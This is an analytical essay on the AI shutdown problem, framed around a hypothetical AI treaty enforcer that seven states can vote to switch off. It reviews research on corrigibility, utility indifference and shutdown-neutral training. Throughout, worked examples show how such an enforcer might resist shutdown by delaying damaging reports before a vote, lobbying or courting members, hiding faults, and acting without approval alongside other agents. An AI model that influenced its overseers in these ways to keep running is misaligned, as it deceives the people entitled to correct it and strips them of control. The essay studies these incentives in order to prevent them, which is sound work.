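# How an AI treaty enforcer could influence the states that can switch it off

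## The view that an enforcer wanting to keep running will work on its voters

No AI system enforces a treaty between states today, but some proposals would give one that job. Suppose seven states sign a treaty and jointly empower an AI system, the enforcer, to detect and punish breaches. The only lawful way to switch it off is a vote by the states, which in that role make up the shutdown body, and five votes are enough. If the enforcer has a preference for running, meaning that it ranks outcomes in which it continues above outcomes in which it is off, then it has a reason to influence those votes. It has this reason even if it cares only about the treaty and would stop the moment five members told it to.

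### What a shutdown vote costs the enforcer

An enforcer whose only aim is to catch cheats can't catch any once it is switched off. Almost any other aim would be blocked in the same way. This is the core of what the literature calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, including staying in operation, serve a very wide range of ends. *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thornley (2024), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Stephen Omohundro made the case for AI systems in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

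Even a modest drop in the chance of losing a vote can give an enforcer reason to influence its voters. Suppose it values continuing at 100 and shutdown at 0, and expects a 30 per cent chance of losing the next vote. Its expected value is then 70. Cutting the chance of losing to 20 per cent raises this to 80, so the enforcer gains from any act that does so while sacrificing less than 10 points. Holding back a report that would annoy a wavering member might achieve this while sacrificing 2 points through weaker enforcement, leaving a net gain of 8.

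That sum depends heavily on valuing shutdown at zero. The enforcer stands to lose the difference between the world with it running and the world without it. If the members would install a replacement that polices the treaty almost as well, and the enforcer cares about enforcement whoever carries it out, shutdown might be worth 90 to it. The same ten-point cut in risk is then worth 1. The argument is therefore strongest if the enforcer believes that the treaty would lapse without it, or that a successor would do the job badly. A faithful enforcer could easily believe either of these, and could be right.

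*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that the possibility of an override discounts the value of nearly any goal an agent regards as settled. The discount is the probability of an override multiplied by the loss it would cause, or 30 points in the example. An agent can accept the discount, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the override, or try to remove them. Clark says the discount gives only the direction of the incentive, and that the agent's response depends on what each option would take and risk. An attempt at influence can fail unnoticed, but it can also provoke the intervention it was meant to prevent, and this second risk can outweigh the likely gain. Suppose an influence campaign has an even chance of working and a one in ten chance of being exposed, after which the members are certain to vote for shutdown. The expected gain is half of 10, or 5, and the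 expected loss is a tenth of 70, or 7, so the campaign isn't worth running. If the chance of exposure is halved, the expected loss falls to 3.5, and the campaign is worthwhile as long as the effort and resources it takes are worth less than 1.5 points. An enforcer with these stakes would therefore lean towards methods that nobody would recognise as a campaign.

Clark argues that giving the enforcer a kinder goal would help less than one would hope. An agent whose goal is human welfare cannot gain by destroying humanity, but misleading the seven delegations that hold the override would barely reduce a total summed over several billion people. Clark acknowledges that this depends on what welfare consists of. If living under accountable institutions is itself part of a good life, everyone governed by the treaty loses when the enforcer captures its overseers, and the total loss is no longer small.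 A designer would have to write that wider value into the goal and ensure that it survives training.

### A theorem about a shutdown button

Thornley gave the argument a more exact form, for a single agent and a single button. Talk of what the agent "prefers" is shorthand here for how it behaves, and carries no claim about an inner life. The agent faces three options:

- Leave: it does nothing to the button, and expects someone to press it with probability *g*.
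- Prevent: it tries to stop the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*.
- Cause: it tries to bring the pressing about, which raises the probability to *h*.

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it keeps running. Its choice among the three options changes only the odds of those two outcomes, not what follows each one. Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent.

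1. Option Set Independence: how it ranks two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. Backward Induction: it looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would go on to do or get in each case, and values its present options accordingly.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two courses of events differ only in whether it tried to influence the button, it does not care which of them happens.
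4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. Better Chances: it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, with B otherwise, to a smaller one.

The proof starts with three futures in which someone presses the button, one for each option, which differ only in what the agent did beforehand. By the third and fourth assumptions, the agent is indifferent among them, and likewise among the three futures in which the button stays unpressed. By transitivity, an agent that prefers one unpressed future to its pressed counterpart prefers every unpressed future to its counterpart. Backward induction turns each option into a gamble between "pressed" and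 "unpressed". Prevent gives the largest chance of "unpressed", so by Better Chances this agent prefers it to the other two options and reliably chooses it. The same steps in reverse show that an agent that would rather be off reliably chooses Cause.

The theorem doesn't use a number like 100. The agent doesn't have to maximise a score, and the strength of its preference makes no difference, because under these assumptions it loses nothing by choosing Prevent. The theorem is appealing because it is so general, but the lack of any downside to Prevent is its least realistic feature.

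Thornley has two further theorems that address assumptions in the first. One concerns whether a useful agent would have a preference about the button at all. An agent that could discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one faces 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. If it can compare every pair and prefers more facts to fewer within each length of life, it can be neutral about at most 6 pairs and must favour one side in the other 30 or more. The same is true if it counts detected breaches instead of facts. The other theorem covers agents that must give something up to influence the button. On Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would rather have 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, and a more patient agent will give up more. States would want a patient enforcer, because deterrence takes years to work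 and the enforcer must accept losses from a confrontation now for better compliance later. But the same patience would make it willing to overlook some breaches now in order to be running next year.

### Putting a vote in place of the button

Most of the set-up carries over. "Pressed" becomes "five members vote to stop", and *g* becomes the chance of that happening if the enforcer leaves the members alone. Prevent covers anything that lowers that chance. Thornley's list of ways to keep people from a button includes hiding unwelcome behaviour, arguing misleadingly, making promises or threats, and enlisting others. All of these are easier to picture when delegations vote than when someone presses a button. The enforcer could promise a government a light inspection, or let it know how closely it might be inspected next time. It could also find a friendly member to make its case in the chamber.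 It would not need to win over everyone, because three refusals out of seven would block shutdown.

Leave, the option of not touching the button, is harder to translate to a treaty enforcer, because the enforcer's ordinary work affects its voters every day. It decides whom to inspect first, how much detail to publish, and when. Suppose it has an accurate and damaging report on a member that is undecided about the coming vote. Its mandate allows it to publish the week before the vote or the week after, but the chance of shutdown is 30 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. An agent of the kind Thornley describes would publish after the vote. Nobody could say when it stopped enforcing and began to lobby, and there may be no neutral schedule to compare its choice with.

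Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem separates two requirements. A safe agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) shows the same division in a diagram: the system makes a first decision, the human chooses whether to request shutdown, and the system then decides whether to obey. The distinction matters because an enforcer that would obey any shutdown vote can still use its first decision to make sure none passes, and its members would not detect this by testing only whether it obeys.

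Soares and colleagues, who named the property of corrigibility in 2015, required an AI both to accept correction or shutdown from those entitled to order it and to avoid deceiving or manipulating them. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the engineer Koen Holtman (2020) built a small simulated world in which an agent can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. The agent runs a car factory and scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once the public presses a button to end petrol production, each petrol car scores minus 2. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step. In any step, the agent may build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the savings to lobby for delay. It lobbies until the button is pressed, then complies at once and builds electric cars. Each round of lobbying means giving up one petrol car,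 or 2 points, while a full step of delay is worth 10 points, because ten petrol cars score 20 and ten electric cars score 10. If one round delays the press by six tenths of a step, the agent gains about 6 points for the 2 it gives up. With enough lobbying power, it puts off the press for the whole life of the factory.

Holtman then added a correction that, when the button is pressed, raises the agent's score by as much as the press lowers it. The agent no longer gains from delay, and in this world the lobbying disappears at every level of lobbying power. Holtman argues, partly by formal proof, that the corrected agent meets six conditions, given stated limits on what the surrounding world may contain. The agent must shut down on command, not block the button, not press it itself, build no successors that ignore it, otherwise do its normal job, and maintain whatever it needs for shutting down.

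Even so, Holtman notes that an agent meeting all six may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) gives an example in which the public can also stop a factory by force. If the factory keeps making petrol cars after the order to stop, people conclude that something has broken, and after about three steps they wreck the petrol line. The corrected agent always obeys the order, so this never happens. But the agent works out its compensation by calculating what an agent that ignored the order would have earned, and that calculation includes the wrecking. A later order would delay the wrecking and increase the compensation, so the agent has a reason to lobby for delay. It lobbies when one round of lobbying delays the order by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not when its lobbying power is higher.

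States could also cut the power or send in troops if a vote had no effect, and an enforcer indifferent to the vote itself might still care about when it takes place. The parallel with Holtman's simulation is limited, though. Holtman's agents optimise perfectly in a world of a few symbols, and they can lobby only because Holtman made lobbying one of their options. The simulation doesn't show how often a real system would lobby, but it does establish that an agent can provably meet a careful list of formal conditions that doesn't rule out lobbying. Holtman doubts that designers can ever completely suppress the remaining incentive to lobby, because nobody knows how to build a sensor for unwanted manipulation. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly reports that one version of the compensating reward does not necessarily remove the incentive to find a way around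 the button.

### Whether a vote to stop would change the enforcer's mind

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that the theorem leaves out the most important event, the request to shut down. He gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. This is consistent, because the dog's preferences change when it is given a command. Thorstad argues that Thornley's agent is like the dog before it has been given one.

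Thorstad therefore adds a step at the beginning in which a human may request shutdown. People do not usually interrupt a useful machine for no reason, so the request is evidence that carrying on will do harm, and the agent should raise its estimate of that risk. If the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small rise can make shutdown the better option. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown. Thorstad connects this to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the agent is unsure what its human wants and learns from what the human does. The request also matters to an agent that respects people's wishes, because such an agent is not indifferent between defying a request and honouring it. This violates Thornley's third assumption, so the proof does not apply to that agent.

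This is a good reply when one person gives one clear instruction, but a shutdown body is a harder case. Suppose five of its seven members vote to stop the enforcer and two vote against. Suppose also that each member judges independently, voting to stop 70 per cent of the time if the enforcer is doing harm and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. The vote then multiplies the odds of harm by about 13, so an enforcer that had put the chance of harm at 10 per cent should raise it to about 59 per cent.

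But one of the five may be a state that the enforcer has just caught cheating. That state would vote to stop in any case, so its vote is no evidence. Without it, the count is four against two and the estimate falls to about 38 per cent. If two allies vote with the cheat out of loyalty, only two informative votes remain on each side and the estimate stays at 10 per cent, even though the treaty's threshold has been met. The cheat's vote is, if anything, a sign that the system is working, because a violator is keenest to stop an effective enforcer. In Thorstad's setting a small rise in the estimate can be enough, because the harm in question is the end of humanity. Members of a treaty would more often want to stop an enforcer because it had become biased, overbearing or expensive, and in those cases the evidence would need to be stronger.

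Respect for human wishes does not settle the matter either, because the governments disagree. Two want the enforcer to continue, perhaps urgently if the cheat is arming against them. An enforcer that weighed wishes by strength or by population might side with those two. It gets a clear answer only if it defers to the procedure and treats five votes as binding, regardless of who cast them or why. That disposition is narrower and more legalistic than caring about what people want, and designers would have to aim for it specifically. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same thing, and Thorstad's added step has a single human making the request, so neither addresses a body whose members disagree.

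Timing is a further difficulty. Thorstad's agent updates when it receives a shutdown request, but an enforcer that tries to sway its voters does so before any request is made. He does require that a safe agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, but only in circumstances where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and he does not address manipulation and deception in general. One could accept his whole argument and still expect an enforcer to slant its reports before a routine vote.

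His argument can also be applied to the enforcer's behavior before the vote. An agent that treats the vote as information about its own faults has a reason to keep it honest, because it can learn nothing from a vote it has rigged. Clark accepts this as the main exception to the discount. An agent that expects its overseers to correct its goal, or its mistakes in pursuing that goal, may gain more from oversight than it loses. Whether this applies to the enforcer depends on whether it thinks the members know something it does not. It will usually think, correctly, that it knows more than they do about who is breaching the treaty, since states would build such a system to see what they cannot see for themselves. But the members are better judges of whether the treaty still serves them and whether enforcement has become oppressive. The extended argument is fairly convincing for votes on those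 last two questions, but weak for a vote that the enforcer sees as an attempt by violators to escape enforcement.

Clark also offers a test for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence. Members may become less inclined to use their override because they have seen accurately how the enforcer behaves and come to trust it, or because the enforcer has degraded their information or their ability to act together. The two look alike from outside. The test is whether the enforcer would still gain from shaping what members see if it had to show them an accurate picture of its conduct. Outright deception fails this test. The postponed report is a less clear case, because the report is true whichever date it is released, but only one date gets it to members in time.

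### Whether a useful means is one the enforcer will take

Thorstad also disputes the argument's starting point, that an agent will try to stay in operation if doing so would help it reach a goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Since agents have many goals at once, predicting what one will do requires knowing what else it values, and how much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that the usual case for self-preservation shows only that survival serves one of an agent's goals. It would need to show that survival serves all of them taken together, including any concern for human preferences.

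This is logically correct, and it refutes any claim that an enforcer must lobby. It is a weaker objection to the worry that an enforcer will try to influence its voters, because Thorstad is addressing a much more extreme claim. He asks whether agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that few people rob banks and fewer still try to rule the world, but he admits that he hopes for his monthly pay. Choosing a convenient week for a report is closer to hoping for pay than to robbing a bank, and many scrupulous people do something similar when they present their work in a good light just before a contract comes up for renewal.

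Clark discusses a related objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow concludes that we should not consider it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the argument need not assume random goals. Early shutdown sets back any goal that takes years of continued operation, and enforcing a treaty is plainly such a goal. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

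Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent in an unfamiliar situation is likely to avoid shutdown, assuming that it is equally likely to have learned any of the goals consistent with its training. An enforcer's first real shutdown vote would be an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake merely because it has never met one, and that it can likewise apply a lesson about honouring shutdown requests to new cases. He is probably right about cases that resemble the lesson. A system trained never to threaten a delegate will likely not threaten a minister, but it is much less certain that this training teaches it anything about the order in which it carries out inspections.

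Thornley anticipated the proposal to train an agent to dislike manipulation, and doubts that the dislike would be general or strong enough. "Manipulation" has no simple definition, so the agent may learn to avoid only the particular tricks that its trainers thought to punish. Thorstad answers that nobody would need to train this specific aversion unless the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That is a fair answer about catastrophes, but an enforcer needs no such disposition to shape votes, only a mild preference for continuing to run and an easy opportunity.

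An enforcer's aversion to misleading members could hold through years of quiet votes and then give way at the first one it was likely to lose. Suppose, in the terms of the first example, that this aversion is worth 15 points to the enforcer. It will pass up a misleading manoeuvre that cuts the risk of shutdown from 30 to 20 per cent, because that is worth only 10 points. If a scandal then raises the risk to 70 per cent, and one misleading briefing would bring it down to 30, the briefing is worth 40 points and the same aversion no longer prevents it.

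## The view that the wish to keep running can be designed out

An enforcer that gains nothing from winning a shutdown vote has no reason to buy votes. Several researchers have tried to build such agents by changing their preferences before anyone gives them power. Most of the proposals assume one agent and one overseer, and some apply better than others to a shutdown body of seven states.

### Making a lost vote as good as a won one

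Holtman's correction to the car factory is a version of utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. *Human Control* sets out a general form, in which the agent earns a normal score for doing its job and a shutdown score for stopping properly. If the vote to stop passes, the agent also receives a compensating term:

compensation = (expected normal score, given that the vote fails) − (expected shutdown score, given that the vote passes)

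For the enforcer in the earlier example, the compensation is 100, so both results of the vote are worth the same to it. It no longer gains anything by cutting the risk of shutdown, and it publishes the report it would otherwise have held back.

The agent plans as though the vote to shut it down could never pass. It therefore has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, such as the channel that carries the members' order, or to avoid creating helpers that ignore the order. For example, an enforcer could hand its inspections to a dozen regional programs. If the members then voted to shut it down, it could stop as instructed and leave those programs running.

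The formula also leaves the enforcer one motive for influencing votes. It no longer cares how often it is stopped, but it can still gain by affecting when. The compensation is based on the normal score *given that the vote to stop it fails*, so the enforcer can raise the compensation by influencing which votes fail. Suppose half of all years are quiet and worth 100 points, and half are crisis years worth 40. If the votes are unrelated to the kind of year, the years in which the enforcer survives average 70, and the compensation makes a lost vote worth 70 too. But if the members stop it in every crisis year and in no quiet year, the surviving years average 100, and so a lost vote is also worth 100. The enforcer can therefore gain up to 30 points by alarming its members whenever enforcement is going badly.

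Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, closes these gaps. The agent imagines one world in which something outside its control has fixed the vote at "continue", and another in which the vote is fixed at "stop". It adds its normal score in the "continue" world to its shutdown score in the "stop" world and chooses the policy with the highest total. The agent gains nothing by changing the vote, and crisis years count the same however the members tend to vote in them. Because stopping properly raises its total score, the agent also keeps the shutdown channel working and avoids creating helpers that would ignore an order.

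Fixing the vote in this way also removes the agent's reason to inform the voters. Suppose the enforcer discovers that its detection software has been falsely accusing one member. It repairs the software because better detection raises its normal score. Telling the members would take effort and change nothing in either imagined world, so it keeps quiet, and they vote without knowing. To prove that causal indifference works, *Human Control* has to assume that an indifferent agent leaves its overseer able to recognise when to stop it. That is a large assumption when members get most of their information about the enforcer's conduct from the enforcer itself. States could score the enforcer on disclosure, but they would then need another way to notice what it left out.

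### Agents that do not compare long lives with short ones

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, has the same doubt about training an agent to dislike manipulation. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. Thornley therefore looks for a simpler condition that would keep even an agent with bad goals from resisting.

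The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Preferring an option here means reliably choosing it, and lacking a preference means choosing at random.

Unlike a tie, a lack of preference in this sense can persist when one option improves. Thornley's example is a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, still does so when the mint has chocolate chips, and always takes mint with chips over plain mint. If pistachio and plain mint were exactly tied for this person, adding the chips would make them prefer the mint. Similarly, a POST-agent never prefers a long life to a short one, however much the long life is improved. Thornley's earlier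 theorems therefore don't apply to the proposal, because they assume that an agent can rank every pair of options.

A real enforcer wouldn't know how long any choice would leave it running. For this case, Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent considers each length of time it might run, works out how well an option would do at that length, and adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. It then chooses the option with the highest total. It behaves much as a person might if they were certain they couldn't influence when they would die.

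Suppose the enforcer must decide whether to publish or withhold the report. If it publishes, it scores 10 points if the members stop it at the next vote and 100 if it continues. Withholding the report lowers both scores by 2 but cuts the risk of shutdown from 30 to 20 per cent. An ordinary agent weights the scores by their probabilities, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73 for publishing and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 98 = 80 for withholding, so it withholds. A Neutrality+ agent adds the scores without weighting them, which gives 10 + 100 = 110 for publishing and 8 + 98 = 106 for withholding, so it publishes.

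The rule therefore removes the enforcer's reason to accept a lower score in order to sway votes, but it doesn't stop influence that raises the score in other ways. If flattering a member gets inspectors into its laboratories sooner, the enforcer scores higher however long it runs, so it will flatter the member regardless of the effect on the vote. If moving a report from one week to another doesn't change the score, the rule doesn't determine which week the enforcer chooses.

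A larger gap for a treaty is that Thornley deals only with shutdown, whereas corrigibility in the original sense also covers accepting modification. Suppose the members vote on halving inspections. The enforcer may run for just as long whichever way the vote goes, so even if it is neutral about being shut down, POST allows it to prefer the full programme, and it has the ordinary reason to lobby for that programme and its budget.

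### What the training has achieved

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce this pattern of choice. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins before a fixed deadline, and can press a button that delays the deadline. Two measures score the result, where *L* is the length of the agent's run:

- Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)
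- Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ most coins obtainable at length *l*)

Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal deadline, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. The agent scores perfectly on both measures if it presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin within reach.

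The training method puts the agent through the same grid many times and gives smaller rewards for lengths it has already chosen often. Each reward is multiplied by λ raised to the power *a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*, where *a* counts earlier choices of that length, *i* is the number of the run and *k* is the number of lengths. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that chose the short length in its first four runs has its fifth reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses short again, and by about 1.23 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

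Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, on 200 grids they had not seen in training. Their usefulness scores were 11 and 18 per cent higher than those of agents trained on coins alone, perhaps because random choice helps prevent agents from memorising the training grids. A language model that chose among written descriptions of the same options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

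A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a test closer to the enforcer's position, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the mean probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. This is encouraging because the models had not trained on that situation. But a Neutrality+ agent would never pay, and a treaty enforcer would face many votes. If it had a 30 per cent chance of paying at each vote, and each choice were independent, the probability that it would pay at least once in five votes would be about 83 per cent. The models tested were also small and answered short prompts, whereas an enforcer would deal with governments for years.

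Thorstad objects that the method reduces the agent's performance too much. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best for each possible run length doesn't account for the good it could do by running longer. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the extra steps let it collect more coins. The neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even if the extra coins are worth a fortune.

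Thorstad is right that the loss has no upper limit in coins, but it does have one as a proportion of the coins available. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 1,000, an agent that splits its choices evenly averages 500.5, just over half the maximum. Cullen and colleagues concede that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent could do well on it only by reliably choosing the longer run, and agents with such a preference are liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that Neutrality+ agents can be useful in the everyday sense, because in an uncertain world they choose firmly between options rather than picking a run length at random.

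For a treaty, the objection is strongest on matters other than members' votes. Members would gladly give up anything the enforcer might achieve by extending its own mandate. They would be less willing to let it neglect a backup generator because it didn't care whether a power cut shut it down.

### Agents that want to stop

Another approach is to give the agent the goal of being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple version, due to Martin and colleagues, in which every operating state has a negative reward and shutdown has a reward of zero. The agent seeks shutdown as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

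Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* develops a more practical version, building on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and useful work is either a secondary goal or what it must do to get people to switch it off. Its designers put it inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch between them. They make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one weak, so that an agent with a worrying ability can use it to reach the switch quickly. If the worry is that the agent could manipulate people, the inner enclosure might open when it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulation.

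Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous systems, but acknowledges that it assumes a lot. Designers must foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities must grow gradually enough for a weaker system to reach the shutdown switch before a dangerous one is built. The weaker system must press the switch at once, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer worries that they would instead strengthen the inner enclosure and try again. The agent might also cause harm in getting itself shut down, or escape the enclosure only after people had come to depend on it.

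The idea is a poor fit for a treaty enforcer. To catch states that hide weapons programmes, an enforcer must be good at working out what officials know and intend, an ability that is meant to trip the valve. If members disable that part of the valve, they lose the protection it was meant to give. An enforcer that wants to be shut down would also still have a reason to influence votes, but in favour of shutdown. If it values shutdown at 100 and continuing at 0, raising the chance of a vote to stop from 30 to 40 per cent gains it 10 points, and it could do this by provoking members with false accusations or oppressive inspections. If shutdown is instead the reward for good work, the enforcer has a reason to influence how members judge that work.

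### Making correction the only goal

The researcher Max Harms proposes giving an agent corrigibility as its single goal. The agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to find and fix its mistakes. Harms hopes obedience, honesty and restraint would follow from this goal, so designers wouldn't have to add them as separate rules.

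To show how such an agent would treat manipulation, Harms describes a household assistant whose owner gets drunk every Friday. Drinking makes the owner less able to correct the assistant, so secretly drugging him to end the habit would seem to serve its goal. The assistant rejects this because it might shift power from him to itself. It explains its concern and drops the subject when he dismisses it. An enforcer built this way would tell its members about the faulty detection software without being asked, since they can't correct a fault they don't know about. It also wouldn't replace their vote with its own estimate of what they really wanted. Harms thinks an agent shouldn't act on its principal's deeper wishes, even if it knows them, unless told to.

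This is the most attractive of the proposals for dealing with manipulation, but the furthest from a working method. Harms uses the stories to illustrate the desired behaviour and does not claim that they show how to produce it. Critics doubt that the behaviours in them share a single underlying idea. Harms accepts that an agent trained on such examples would first learn separate habits, and that getting these to merge into one goal would be hard.

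Harms also leaves open whether a team of people can be a principal. In some of the stories, the assistant answers to two people. When one wants a drug factory and the other forbids it, the assistant chooses not to build it because that has less impact. An enforcer with the same habit would stop inspecting any member that objected. When one of the two orders a shutdown so that he can alter the assistant alone, it shouts a warning to the other and then complies. An enforcer that did the same would obey one state's order even if the treaty required five votes.

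An agent that obeys one person normally gives priority to the latest instruction, which can cause problems when it answers to a group. Suppose five people vote in turn on whether an agent should take action A or B, and the votes come in the order AAAAB. If the agent treats each vote as a new instruction from a single principal, it takes action B, even though four of the five people wanted A. Had the same people voted in the order BAAAA, it would have taken A. But if one person had said A four times and then B, B would be correct, because people are allowed to change their minds.

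To get the right answer in both cases, the agent must treat the five votes as parts of one decision. It must ignore the order of votes within that decision and let a later decision by the whole group replace an earlier one. Someone must then determine which votes belong together. Suppose four of the seven treaty members vote on Monday to stop the enforcer, and a fifth joins them on Thursday. The enforcer must stop if all five votes belong to one decision, but it keeps running if the vote closed on Wednesday. The treaty should set a deadline, because an enforcer that had to infer one would be deciding whether it keeps running.

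Even with a deadline, it isn't obvious how to empower a group whose members disagree. If the enforcer helps two undecided members understand a complaint against it, they may supply the missing votes for shutdown. This strengthens the states that want to stop it and weakens the three that could otherwise have blocked them. Giving a single principal more information is nearly always corrigible, but an enforcer with seven principals must also decide whom to inform and when, and any decision can favour one side.

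### Defence against a state that is cheating

A violator facing punishment might attack the enforcer instead of seeking votes against it. Members would presumably want the enforcer to resist, but not all of these designs would make it do so. Utility indifference can be set up to compensate the enforcer only for an authorised shutdown, meaning one that members order through the treaty's own procedure. If a violator cuts the power, the enforcer then loses 100 points without compensation, so it has a reason to protect itself. But it has no such reason to stop the same violator from bribing members to get five votes, or to warn the other members, because it is compensated for a shutdown by vote however the votes were obtained.

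POST does not distinguish between a vote to shut the enforcer down and an act of sabotage, since both merely shorten the agent's life. If spending 2 points on security cut the risk of sabotage from 30 to 20 per cent, the numbers would be the same as for the withheld report, and under Neutrality+ the enforcer would again not spend the points. Members could partly solve this by making the protection of treaty equipment one of the enforcer's tasks, so that it would treat a break-in as a breach to detect and punish. It would still have no interest in surviving, so member states would have to guard it against an attack that destroyed it outright. A shutdown-seeking enforcer would be worse, because such an attack would achieve its goal.

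Harms's approach gives the most sensible result. The assistant in the stories hurries out of the way of a speeding car, because nobody could easily correct it if it were injured, but it goes into an indefinite coma on command without protest. An enforcer that followed this pattern would resist sabotage that stopped its members from correcting it, but would accept their vote to shut it down. A violator might make the two hard to tell apart by forging votes or threatening delegates, so the enforcer would have a legitimate reason to investigate how its members came to vote as they did. If any preference for running had survived its training, it would also have an excuse to reject votes it disliked.

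### Several corrigible systems together

A design that works for one system may not be enough if the enforcer consists of several agents, or works alongside the AI systems of member states. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each defer to a human when alone can stop deferring when together.

Proponents start from a game in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or stop it, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how good its action would be. Suppose it expects a benefit of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the human makes errors at a rate set by β. The agent waits only if the size of μ is at most σ²/2β. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. If better information halves σ, the limit falls to 0.125, and if the human becomes twice as erratic, it falls to 0.25. Both changes could apply to an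 enforcer that knows more than its overseers and answers to a divided assembly, so it would wait in fewer cases.

Agrawal and colleagues then add another agent. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, under one manager who can stop both. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, and if both run they share a budget. An agent on its own would ask the manager first, because it values asking at 0.49 and launching without permission at 0.48. When there are two, each expects that if it asks, the manager may run only the other campaign. Both therefore launch without asking and, by their own estimates, get −0.10 and 0.10, when each could have had about 0.4 by waiting. Two regional branches of an enforcer, competing for the same inspectors, could be in a similar position.

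This problem disappears for any number of agents if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. But small departures from that sum are enough to bring it back. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will wait, because the limit is 0.5. If acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15, it acts without asking whenever it expects the other to act. The model has a single human overseer and agents that choose simultaneously without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues leave cases with several principals to future work and expect them to be harder.

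In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example closer to a treaty, in which two nations' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. Each system scores 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, but when both are running there are two stable outcomes, both waiting and both acting. A system does better by waiting as long as it puts the chance that the other will act below two in three. An enforcer that had just caught a state preparing an attack might well put that chance higher.

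## Two views on how much power an enforcer should hold

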